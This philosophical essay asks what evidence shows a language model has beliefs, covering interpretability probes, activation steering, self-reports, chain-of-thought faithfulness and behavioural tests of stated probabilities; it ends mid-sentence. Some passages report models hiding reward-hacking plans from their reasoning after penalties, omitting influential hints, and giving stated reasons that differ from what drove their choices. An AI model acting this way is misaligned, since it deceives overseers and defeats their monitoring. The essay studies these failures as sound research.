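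A follower of Ryle would ask why a belief needs an inner representation. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that on many accounts it does not. They look inside the model for a practical reason. Economists can find out what a person believes by offering a bet, but a language model can't collect the winnings and may not want them. Herrmann and Levinstein also wrote that models did not plan over the long term and could only output text, which is less true of agents that run commands. If the backup agent's goal is to keep the files safe, deleting the originals is much like betting that the first copy is good.

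### Internal access or varied behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the fullest case for relying on a model's internal states. They review the main philosophical theories of what makes something a representation and argue that language models meet the conditions of each. Depending on the theory, a representation must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection such as evolution or training.

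Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data did not describe the rules or the board, yet the model learned to continue a list with legal moves. Probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. This suggests that the model keeps track of the board, much as a person playing blindfold would.

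In a passage that Friedman and Duede quote, Goldstein and Levinstein write that behavioural evidence is much more limited for language models than for humans, but that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". Even so, they think a system with beliefs and desires needs stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations, and they call the evidence for those dispositions inconclusive. Their case is strongest for the claim that models represent things, which is weaker than the claim that they believe things.

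Friedman and Duede reply that internal methods alone cannot show which mental state a representation amounts to. A person can accept a statement, treating it as true for some purpose, without believing it. An accepted statement can guide what a model says, apply across subjects and fit with other accepted statements, so a representation of acceptance might pass the same tests as a representation of belief. People normally distinguish the two by watching what someone does as the evidence and practical stakes change. An ordinary truth probe can't tell them apart because its training labels record only whether statements are true.

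Another worry is that what researchers find in a model's activations depends on the concepts they bring to it. In the Othello work, the results depended heavily on whether researchers labelled each piece by its colour or by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. A researcher who had tried only the colour labels might have concluded that the model had no clear representation of the board.

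Friedman and Duede offer research on weakly electric fish as an example to follow. These fish sense objects through distortions in an electric field around their bodies, and researchers had studied them by applying signals to the whole body. The recordings were available all along, but nobody knew which signals to try until researchers watched the fish hunt and noticed that prey produce signals over a small area. This led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

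This argument supports varying the conditions more strongly than it supports relying on outputs. An engineer can tell the backup agent that the files are the only copies of the payroll records, leave the evidence about the first copy unchanged, and compare the activations before and after. If a probe's reading for "the backup is complete" falls sharply when only the stakes have risen, the probe probably doesn't measure belief alone. The engineer has varied the agent's situation, as Friedman and Duede recommend, but her evidence is internal. They don't object to combining the methods, although they would start from behaviour. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, also present behavioural tests as a complement to studying internals. They point out that two negotiators can win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats, so their results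 alone would not distinguish them.

### Checking a probe against behaviour

Showing that a probe measures belief may require behavioural evidence. A truth probe is trained on statements labelled according to facts that don't depend on the model, such as Tripoli being in Libya. These labels match the model's beliefs only if it believes the true statements and disbelieves the false ones. The usual reason for thinking it does is that it answers questions about them correctly.

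Tests of lie detection depend on outputs even more openly. In the data for the case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise answers correctly. Cooney confirmed the hidden beliefs of the 13 model organisms from their chains of thought and their performance on other tasks. Both checks use text the models wrote. Burns and colleagues' method used no labels, but the only way to discover that it was detecting the word "not" was to compare its results with the truth.

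Engineers must first check a probe against a model's behaviour, but the probe may later reveal more than that behaviour did. Quine's comparison with diseases shows how. Doctors first check a laboratory test on patients they have already diagnosed from symptoms. Once the test has proved reliable, they can use it to find the disease in someone who feels well, and may even decide that some of the original diagnoses were wrong. Similarly, once a probe has proved reliable, engineers could use it to find a belief that the model never expresses.

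A medical test checked only on people with a fever may fail in people without one, if the infection takes a different form in them. Similarly, a probe checked only on lies that a prompt asked for may fail on a model that has learned to conceal something. The sharp drop that Cooney found suggests that using probes this way is unsafe at present. A moderate behaviourist can admit a probe's reading as evidence, but should give it little weight in situations unlike those in which the probe was checked.

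### What changing the activations adds

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe extracts. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that Othello-GPT's activations might have stored only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules during its own training and computed the board from those moves. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations so that the probe would read a square differently. The model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, so the model was using the information. This test can't be run on Uttal's two sealed programs, because an observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot change the number that one of them stores.

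According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark applied the same idea to truth by asking a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, and changing the activations that seemed to mark it as true into ones that marked it as false. If the model then does systematically worse at the task, that is evidence that it was using those activations to represent truth. But the evidence covers only one narrow task, and a belief should influence many tasks.

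Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tracked two competing answers as a model reasoned. A prompt might state, for example, that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. The researchers copied activations from the model's reasoning into a separate prompt, let the model continue it, and recorded whether the continuation mentioned Paris or New York. They calculated a score between −1 and 1 from many such trials, which is positive when the correct answer appears more often. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the median score on factual questions was 0.45 with no false claim in the prompt and −0.35 with one. Mentioning the wrong answer without a false claim, as in "New York is a city", lowered the median only to 0.34, so the score reflects more than which words the prompt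 contains.

But the score may not measure belief. When a prompt contained a false claim and an instruction to trust its own knowledge, Gemma's median score was −0.01. When the instruction was instead to treat the user as absolutely authoritative, the median was −0.49. An instruction to defer to the user provides almost no evidence about whether the claim is true. The score could be tracking which answer the model is about to give, or which one it accepts for the sake of the conversation.

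The researchers then added activations associated with the answer the model had not chosen, at intervals during its reasoning. In 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the task, this shifted the final difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers towards that answer, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If Paris led New York by 3 points before the change and by 2 points after it, the trial counted as a success, even though the model would still normally answer "Paris". This is evidence that these activations influence the answer, but it doesn't show that they usually decide it.

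An engineer could change a model's activations to investigate why an agent makes a second backup copy. Suppose a probe seems to detect doubt about the first copy, and she weakens the corresponding activations without changing the prompt. If the agent then makes a second copy in 50 of 1,000 runs, down from 940, whatever she weakened was helping to produce those copies. Rewriting the prompt would show this less directly, because a new prompt changes many activations at once. She still has to count the agent's commands to see the effect. She also has to try other tasks, because if the agent stops double-checking invoices and addresses as well, she has probably weakened its general caution rather than a doubt about this backup.

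## What a model's statements about itself are evidence of

The engineer could also ask the agent why it made the second copy. Suppose it replies, "I believe the first copy may be incomplete." This is a self-report, a statement by a system about its own beliefs, goals or reasons. We usually believe people when they make such statements. The doctrine that Ryle attacked justifies this by claiming that each mind observes its own workings directly and cannot be mistaken about at least some of them. Behaviourists reject that justification, so they need another account of what self-reports are evidence of.

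### Avowals and what controls them

Ryle called phrases such as "I want", "I intend" and "I guess" "avowals". He thought people mainly use them for something other than describing themselves. A diner who says "I want the bill" is making a request, and it would be absurd for the waiter to ask how the diner knows that. Likewise, "I believe the first copy may be incomplete" can be mainly a cautious statement about the copy. Someone with this belief is disposed to say so, just as Ryle's skater is disposed to tell people that the ice is thin. The statement is therefore evidence of the belief in the same way as making a second copy is, and other behaviour can outweigh it.

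Ryle still relied on talk more than on any other behaviour, provided it was spontaneous and frank. A lorry driver who urgently asks for the road to London shows that he is anxious to find it, although he says nothing about his state of mind. Speech is meant to be understood, so listeners need to do detective work only when a speaker is guarded, to find out what he would otherwise have said and why he is holding it back. Ryle thought that people learn about themselves in much the same way, by noticing what they say, with the advantage that they can also hear what they say silently to themselves.

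Skinner (1945), in *The operational analysis of psychological terms*, traced people's statements about themselves to training by other people. Parents can teach a child the word "toothache" from visible signs. They can also teach a word using public objects, and the child may then extend it to a private sensation. For example, a child who has learned "sharp" from needles may later call a pain sharp.

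Moore (2001) points out in *On Psychological Terms That Appeal to the Mental* that the grammar of a self-report does not show what controls it. Someone may say "I am in pain" because of an injury, but a hypochondriac may say it because it brings attention, and a malingerer because it gets them out of work. Moore expects listeners to look for further signs before they accept the report.

### When people misreport their reasons

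Even sincere people can be wrong about why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word-association task, which included naming a detergent. The experimenters had chosen eight of the pairs to make particular answers more likely. "Ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to make students more likely to name Tide. All eight pairs worked, on average doubling the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they had given their answers, the students almost never mentioned the pairs, although nearly all of them could remember the words. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

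Some of these explanations may have been right. If 10 per cent of students name Tide anyway, about half of those who named it after learning the pair would have done so without it, and nobody can tell which half. Nisbett and Wilson therefore compared totals for each target word. They divided the number of students who said, when asked directly, that the pairs had influenced them by the estimated number who really had been influenced. Accurate reports would have given a ratio of about 100 per cent for every word, but the ratios ranged from 0, where nobody reported a real influence, to 244 per cent, where far more students reported one than had probably been affected.

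Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it. In another of their studies, students read an extract from a novel by John Updike, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86 per cent said that it increased the extract's emotional impact, although it made no detectable difference. Students whose version left out the description predicted almost exactly the effects that the others reported, so reading it gave people no better idea of how it had affected them.

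These studies do not show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because the experimenters openly chose situations in which they expected mistakes. They also thought that people report correctly when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, disputes the usual reading of their best-known case, in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. The article argues that introspection is about the process of deciding, whereas the position of the stockings is a cause of that process, so a mistake about the cause does not discredit introspection. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it does not make the shoppers'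 answers better evidence of what caused their choices, and an engineer who asks the agent about its second copy wants to know the cause.

### How a language model learns to describe itself

The problem is more serious for language models because of how they learn to talk about themselves. A model first learns to continue human text, including many sentences in which people say what they believe and why they acted. "I copied the files again because I was worried" is a likely sentence in a story about a careful administrator. A model may write it for that reason alone, whatever caused it to copy the files again. The students in the detergent study also relied on common ideas about why people act, but those ideas were at least about people like them.

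Developers train a language model to answer as an assistant, including when users ask about the model itself. One company might reward the reply "I have no beliefs", and another might reward "I am not sure whether I have beliefs". After enough training, each model will probably give the reply its company rewarded, even if the two models are otherwise alike. A model's denial that it has beliefs is therefore no better evidence than its claim to have them. The reply is not what Ryle called unstudied talk, because training prepared it before the user asked.

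In Skinner's account, parents teaching a child to report pain can look for visible signs, such as a swollen cheek. People who rate a model's answers about itself often see only the text, so they can reward reports for sounding right but not for matching something inside the model. They can more easily check reports about what the model would do. If it says that it would choose the safer of two programs, they can offer it the choice many times and reward the report only if it is true.

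### Stated reasons and actual choices

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared what models said had mattered most in a choice with what seemed to have driven it. Each problem offered two options, A and B, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The problems covered software, drugs and public policies. In the software problems, the model had to choose the option that would best serve a small engineering team over five years, given ratings for capability, adoption ease, reliability and maintainability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model answered with a letter and the single most important attribute, such as "B. Capability."

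The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B in eight settings, each model with and without extended reasoning. For each theme, they used 400 problems to estimate a model's priorities and another 100 to test the estimate. They presented each problem in four versions, changing the order of the attributes and swapping the labels A and B, and sampled three answers to each version. This gave 4,800 answers for the estimate and 1,200 for the test per theme in each setting.

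To estimate the priorities, they fitted a logistic model. If p is the probability that the language model chooses A, and d₁ to d₄ are the numbers of levels by which A beats B on the four attributes, then:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

The weights β₁ to β₄ measure how strongly each attribute affects the choice, and β₀ allows for a general tendency to choose A. Suppose the weights are 0.9 for capability, 0.3 for adoption ease, 0.6 for reliability and 0.4 for maintainability, and β₀ is zero. Backup program A is one level better than B on capability and adoption ease, one level worse on reliability, and equal on maintainability. The right-hand side is 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.6, which gives A a probability of about 65 per cent, so the equation predicts A. Capability is the inferred driver because it contributes most to that prediction. If the model answers "A. Adoption ease",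 its choice matches the prediction, but its stated reason differs from the inferred driver.

| Theme | Choices that matched the equation's prediction | Named attributes that matched the inferred driver | Top-scored attributes, from a fresh conversation, that matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% | 63.3% |
| Policy | 83.2% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% | 54.1% |
| All three | 80.4% | 61.0% | 61.3% |

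The equation predicted four-fifths of the choices in problems it had not been fitted to, so the models were not choosing arbitrarily. Their stated reasons were less predictable but still informative, because they matched the driver more often than the quarter of the time expected from naming one of the four attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced the durability of a drug with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of the border on its label, the models named the obviously irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3 per cent of cases.

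For the last column, the researchers showed the same model the two options in a fresh conversation and had it score how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1, without making a choice. Its top-scored attribute matched the inferred driver about as often as the reason given by the instance that had made the choice did. This resembles the Updike study, in which students who had not read the description predicted the same effects as those who had. The result suggests that the models were naming plausible reasons and had no special access to their own decisions. But the two instances ran on the same weights and probably shared the same priorities, so a different model would be a better outside observer.

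Extended reasoning improved the match between the stated reason and the inferred driver in all three themes for three of the four model families. The match was lower in all three themes for Ministral, whose reasoning version is a separately trained model.

This does not show that the models misreported their reasons 39 per cent of the time, because the inferred driver is only the largest term in an equation that fits the choices, or an intervening variable in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense. Instead of adding up weighted differences, a model might reject any drug with low safety and otherwise ignore safety. The equation would then give safety a moderate weight in every problem, and a model that correctly named safety as its reason for rejecting a drug could appear to be mistaken. Freedman and Toni got similar results with two alternative behavioural models, which makes it less likely that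 the results depend on one equation, but those models are also reconstructions from the choices.

Some of the mismatches are close calls. If capability contributes 0.61 to a choice and reliability 0.60, a model that names reliability has hardly made an error. The stated reason differed from the driver 42 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest together, and 11 per cent of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

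The strongest evidence against the stated reasons comes from changing the problems. From three settings, the researchers took 314 cases in which the model's stated reason differed from the inferred driver. Removing the inferred driver from the prompt changed the model's choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, while removing the attribute the model had named changed it in 36 per cent. The equation was therefore the better guide to what mattered when the two conflicted, although the named attribute often mattered too. A behaviourist can accept this test without taking a view on what happens inside the model, because it compares one kind of output with another.

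Freedman and Toni describe their finding as a weak, local form of "superficial belief", borrowing from Schwitzgebel's superficialism. They accept that it falls short of stronger standards for belief and comes from artificial problems. "Belief" may also be the wrong word, because the weights show what a model favours rather than what it takes to be true, so they look more like preferences.

### Written reasoning as a report

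A model's chain of thought is closer to Ryle's unstudied talk than to an answer to "Why did you do that?", because the model writes it while reaching a decision rather than afterwards to explain it. It can help cause the decision, because it becomes part of the model's context. But it may leave out something that influenced the decision.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Like the shoppers, they justified their choice by citing features of the options.

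Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2025, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful, and it improves on the detergent study because researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without the hint. They must still allow for chance, because a model that samples its answers will sometimes switch even when the hint has no effect.

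These omissions show that written reasoning is incomplete, but what it does contain may still be true. An engineer can test whether a particular sentence affects what the agent does. If the backup agent writes "The log contains a warning, so I should copy the files again", she can delete that sentence, let the agent continue from there and count how often it copies the files again. If it does so much less often than before, the sentence was helping to cause the second copies.

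Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported penalising a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down the plan. Ryle would call the resulting reasoning guarded talk, and an observer who didn't know about the penalty could easily have mistaken it for frankness.

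### Checking reports against activations

An engineer who has a model's weights is better placed to check its reports about itself than a parent teaching a child the word "toothache", who can't observe the child's pain. The engineer can record the activations that a report is supposed to be about, or change them and see whether the report changes too.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used recordings in this way when they showed models examples paired with the kind of measurement behind their Paris and New York score, then asked each model to predict the measurement for its own current state. The models often predicted it well above chance. In effect, the researchers used an inner state itself to teach a word for it, which the parents in Skinner's account could not do.

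A model might succeed at this task without monitoring anything. False claims in the prompt lower the score, and the model could learn this rule from the examples, as could an outsider who saw only the prompts. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report that they also verified the ability causally. Such a check is essential because if researchers change the activations but not the text, the model can no longer infer the answer from the prompt.

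In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published an experiment that used changes of this sort. He recorded activations associated with a concept, added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and it almost never claimed to notice one when he had added nothing. It did so before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own output, the way Ryle thought people learn about their own minds by observing what they say and do.

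A model's report of an added concept can be good evidence even if the model usually fails to report one. Suppose a model reports an added concept in 20 per cent of the trials that contain one and in 1 per cent of the trials that don't. If half of all trials contain an added concept, then when the model reports one, there is about a 95 per cent chance that it is there. When the model reports nothing, the chance falls only from 50 to about 45 per cent.

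Experiments like these largely meet the behaviourist's demand for public checking. The experimenter knows what she changed without having to trust the model's report, as no introspective psychologist in Wundt's time could. Outsiders cannot repeat Lindsey's experiment on the same model, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used versions of Llama and Gemma whose weights anyone can download, and they released their code.

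Whether a model noticed an added concept is also much easier to verify than whether it knows why it acted. To test the agent's explanation of its second copy, the engineer would need to change the cause of the copy and see whether the explanation changes too. Suppose she has found activations that make the agent follow the rule about duplicates, and others that reflect doubt about the first copy. She strengthens the first set until the agent makes a second copy even when the log shows that the first succeeded, and checks that the doubt activations stay low. If the agent still says it was worried about the first copy, its explanation does not depend on what made it act.

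## Testing from outputs alone whether a model has beliefs

The administrator who reads "The backup is complete" cannot record or change the agent's activations. She can only ask further questions and watch what the agent does. Saying that it believes the backup is complete is useful if this helps her predict outputs she has not yet seen. She might predict that the agent will delete the originals, tell a colleague that nothing is missing and decline an offer to run the copy again. If she needs a separate rule for each of these outputs, the word "belief" adds nothing to her list of rules.

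Interpretationists think that a system which passes a test based on outputs alone has the belief, while representationalists can treat the result as evidence of the belief. Either way, the test has to be strict, because an observer who may revise the agent's supposed beliefs and goals after every surprise can make them fit any behaviour.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, made the test strict by giving the observer very little to adjust. They questioned nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, about cases with one unknown fact. In the medical cases, a model read details such as a patient's age and body mass index, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Other cases came from transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify who among them is secretly playing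 a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a named player was one. The rest described social science experiments, and the unknown was whether one condition would produce a higher average result than another.

Each model answered 16 questions about each of the 500 cases in every domain. Three questions asked how likely the unknown was, once as a number between 0 and 1, once on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision. One simply asked what to do, such as whether to screen the patient. Four gave a rule, such as to screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent. Four stated how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one, and four offered a bet.

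The hypothesis is that all 16 answers to a case depend on a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1. Smolin and Wilder interpret z as how strongly the model believes that the unknown is true. They used most of the cases to learn how each answer depends on z. In new cases, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For example, they predicted the 13 decisions from the three answers about likelihood.

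### From a degree of belief to a choice

If p is the probability that the model says yes to a particular decision, the equation is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z)), with β > 0

Each decision has its own α and β, which together set a threshold, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no. β also determines how sharply the model's choices change around that threshold.

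Suppose a bet gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. The expected gain is 2z − (1 − z), or 3z − 1, which is positive when z is above one third. If z is 0.4, the expected gain is 0.2 points, so the model should accept, even though it gives the disease a less than even chance. If the gain is r points instead of 2, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). The table shows the four bets that the models received and the choices that maximise the expected gain for two values of z.

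| Gain if true, for a loss of 1 point if false | Threshold | Choice if z = 0.15 | Choice if z = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 33.3% | Decline | Accept |
| 4 points | 20% | Decline | Accept |
| 9 points | 10% | Accept | Accept |
| 19 points | 5% | Accept | Accept |

An observer can also use the table to infer z from a model's choices. A model that accepts at 9 points and declines at 4 probably has a z between 10 and 20 per cent, and should state a probability in that range when asked.

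The equation allows for inconsistent choices. If the threshold is exactly one third, α is 0.69 times β. For the 2-point bet with z at 0.4, the probability of acceptance is then about 57 per cent when β is 1 and about 95 per cent when β is 10.

Because β must be positive, a model must become more likely to say yes as z rises. Without some such restriction, z would not have to behave like a belief. For instance, a single number z could encode all 16 answers in its decimal places, and a contrived rule could decode them. The model's stated probability also fixes the scale of z, because the equations assume that this probability equals z on average. No value of z would therefore fit a model that stated high probabilities for the patients it refused to screen and low ones for those it screened.

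### How well the number predicted

Smolin and Wilder measured success mainly by concordance, which is how often their predictions correctly ordered two cases in which a model had answered a question differently. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Their likelihood of saying yes rose only weakly and erratically with z, whereas the highly capable models came close to switching from no to yes at a threshold.

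Using two numbers instead of z, or a more flexible curve instead of the equation, did not detectably improve the predictions. This is evidence against the idea that the models drew on several unrelated tendencies, at least for these 16 questions.

This first test was lenient in that it allowed each question its own threshold. A model that accepted the 2-point bet only when z exceeded 0.6 could still pass. In a harder test, the researchers took each threshold from the question's wording and used one α and one β for all questions. They fitted the equation without one type of question and one domain, then predicted answers to that type of question in that domain. Predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for the less capable ones. The less capable models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule. This might be reasonable caution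 about gambling, so it does not prove that they had no stable view of the patient.

The researchers also tested how much one stated probability reveals. In the best models, it achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, measured by how far concordance exceeded chance (0.50). For example, if concordance was 0.90 using all the other answers and 0.87 using the stated probability alone, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93 per cent. In weak models, the stated probability was much less predictive.

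### What kind of thing z is

By MacCorquodale and Meehl's tests, z is an intervening variable, because the researchers calculate it entirely from a model's answers. They could replace it with 1 − z, call that "doubt", and make exactly the same predictions. But z does more than summarise the answers they used to fit it, since it also predicts answers to other types of question.

A short program could also pass the kidney test. It might add points for age, diabetes and high blood pressure, convert the total into a probability and compare it with the threshold in each question. Its z would predict every answer, yet few people would say that the program believes anything about the patient. An interpretationist could reply that belief requires success across a much wider range of subjects, and that the program can't, for example, play Werewolf. A representationalist would take the example to show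 why predicting answers is not enough to establish belief.

Smolin and Wilder do not claim that z exists inside the model. They grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs, and they leave open whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state. They also warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence as people do. Their evidence covers single decisions about a yes-or-no fact, so it does not show that one z would predict what an agent does over a long task such as clearing a server.

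### Whether confidence attributions are literally true

Many researchers write about a model's confidence as if it were a fact about the model. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether these researchers mean this literally and whether they are right. Among philosophers, mentalists treat a credence, or degree of belief, as a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour, while behaviourists treat it as a quantity that an observer can derive from consistent choices, as economists often do.

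Keeling and Street argue that researchers usually mean the mental state. Developers say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, and worry that a model might merely imitate a person with well-judged confidence. This worry makes sense only if the model has a confidence of its own that the imitation could misrepresent. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models that flatter their users, is one exception. It defines a model's beliefs as the probabilities the model states and does not assume that these match anything inside it.

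If attributions of belief to language models are literal, they can be false. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences but think the evidence is inconclusive. A model that finds its way through a simulated space may have degrees of confidence about where things are, or it may only use statistical patterns in language that happen to give the right answers. Probes that predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true support the case that the model has some attitude to the statement, but that attitude might not be belief and might not come in degrees.

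Keeling and Street also doubt the methods that researchers use to measure credences. One method is to ask for a number, but the model samples its reply, so it might have given a different number. Another is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The count depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 70 per cent and "no" 30 per cent at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 7:3 to 49:9, which raises "yes" to about 84 per cent. It would be strange if changing this setting made the model more confident. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, but they think researchers would still need a reason to believe that the counts measure confidence.

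The remaining method uses the probability a model gives the token "Yes" as a measure of its belief. But a model can also agree by saying "sure" or "absolutely", and the probabilities change if the user rewords the question. Researchers can add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, but it is unclear how to combine a 70 per cent probability of "Yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably".

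Smolin and Wilder's later results answer some of these doubts if "credence" has the behaviourist meaning. They provide evidence of consistent choices, which Keeling and Street say a behaviourist attribution would need. They also suggest that counting answers is the wrong method for strong models. A model with a z of 0.4 and a sharp threshold will accept the 2-point bet almost every time, so the frequency of acceptance is a poor measure of its confidence. A single stated probability is a random draw, but in the best models it predicts the other answers nearly as well as all of them together. None of this establishes a credence in the mentalist sense. A moderate behaviourist can say that a model literally has a credence in the behaviourist sense and treat the mental state as a further hypothesis.

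### When actions reveal more than reports

A model's stated probability may predict its choices well and still leave out something that influences those choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions in four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked them to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

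If the probability a model states is the belief behind its diagnoses, the diagnoses should reveal nothing further about who is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent probability of being ill, and 30 of them turn out to be ill, so the stated probability matches the overall rate. The model diagnosed the illness in 20 of these patients, of whom 12 were ill, while 18 of the other 80 were ill. The rate of illness was 60 per cent among the diagnosed patients and 22.5 per cent among the rest, so the diagnoses contained information that the stated probability did not.

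Yamin and colleagues can draw this conclusion without knowing the model's preferences. They assume only that it chooses roughly in line with some preferences over actions and outcomes. This is useful because the same choice can fit different combinations of preferences and beliefs, as *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out.

The models tested were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test of statistical independence. Llama failed by the widest margin. Adding its decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 15 per cent, compared with 5 to 6 per cent for the others.

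The researchers also checked whether choices shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the evidence was compatible with a consistent direction but too weak to show a definite shift every time, and Llama violated the condition on one task. The check is necessary because an agent that stated random probabilities and chose at random would pass the independence test, since neither its stated probabilities nor its choices would depend on who was ill.

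The use of separate conversations may explain some of the information missing from the reports. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the diagnosis separately so that the first answer could not influence the second. If the model happened to reason badly about a patient when stating a probability, and better when making the diagnosis, the diagnosis would contain information that the stated probability did not. This could happen even if the model acted exactly on its current estimate in each conversation. Smolin and Wilder ran a related test with z, which they inferred from all 16 answers, and for highly capable models found an average violation of less than 5 per cent on their own relative measure. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the result fits the view that a single report is a noisy measurement.

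Passing these tests does not prove that a model believes what it reports. Yamin and colleagues describe passing as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" and note that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport on purpose. The tests would not expose the backup agent if it always acted in line with its lies while the administrator was testing it.

### Probabilities that do not add up

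An agent's beliefs can guide its choices and still break the rules of probability. The law of total probability, for example, requires the probability of a claim to equal the average of its probabilities in each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. Suppose the agent says there is an 80 per cent chance that the log is free of warnings. It also says the backup has a 95 per cent chance of being complete if the log has no warnings, and a 30 per cent chance if it has some. The overall probability that the backup is complete should then be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82. If the agent states 0.6 instead, its answers are incoherent.

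*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure inconsistencies of this general kind in models' probabilistic beliefs. Smolin and Wilder cite it as evidence that stated beliefs can violate the axioms of probability. Yamin and colleagues also found violations, and in their version of the test, models were typically much less consistent than a simple statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities. Models whose choices closely matched their reports did not necessarily do well on this test.

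Some apparent incoherence is only noise from the wording. *Latent Coherence* (2026) separated this noise from real incoherence in seven frontier models by comparing different wordings of the same question. Three of the seven had incoherence that persisted across wordings and varied from one item to another. Within every model, large violations of coherence tended to accompany inaccurate answers, so they may be a useful warning even to someone who doesn't care whether the model has beliefs. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that question order strongly affected the probabilities two models stated, although both combined evidence almost correctly overall.

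Smolin and Wilder reply that people's probabilities are also inconsistent, and nobody concludes that people have no beliefs. I think they are right on this point. A man who overestimates the chance of rain but always takes an umbrella when he says rain is likely has a belief about rain. Inconsistent probabilities are a better argument against treating a stated 0.6 as exact than against attributing any belief at all. There is also some evidence that larger models break logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones, from earlier work cited in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025).

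### Varying the stakes and the evidence

A defence lawyer may accept her client's innocence in court while privately thinking he is guilty. Her statements in court are consistent with one another, so their coherence alone would not show whether she believes them. But acceptance depends on her purpose and belief should depend on the evidence, so an observer can test for the difference by changing either the purpose or the evidence while holding the other fixed.

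Changing the stakes requires some care, because a higher cost of error can change what an agent does without changing what it believes. Suppose a second copy costs the company 1 unit and losing the files costs L units. If z is the agent's degree of belief that the first copy is complete, deleting the originals straight away is the better choice when:

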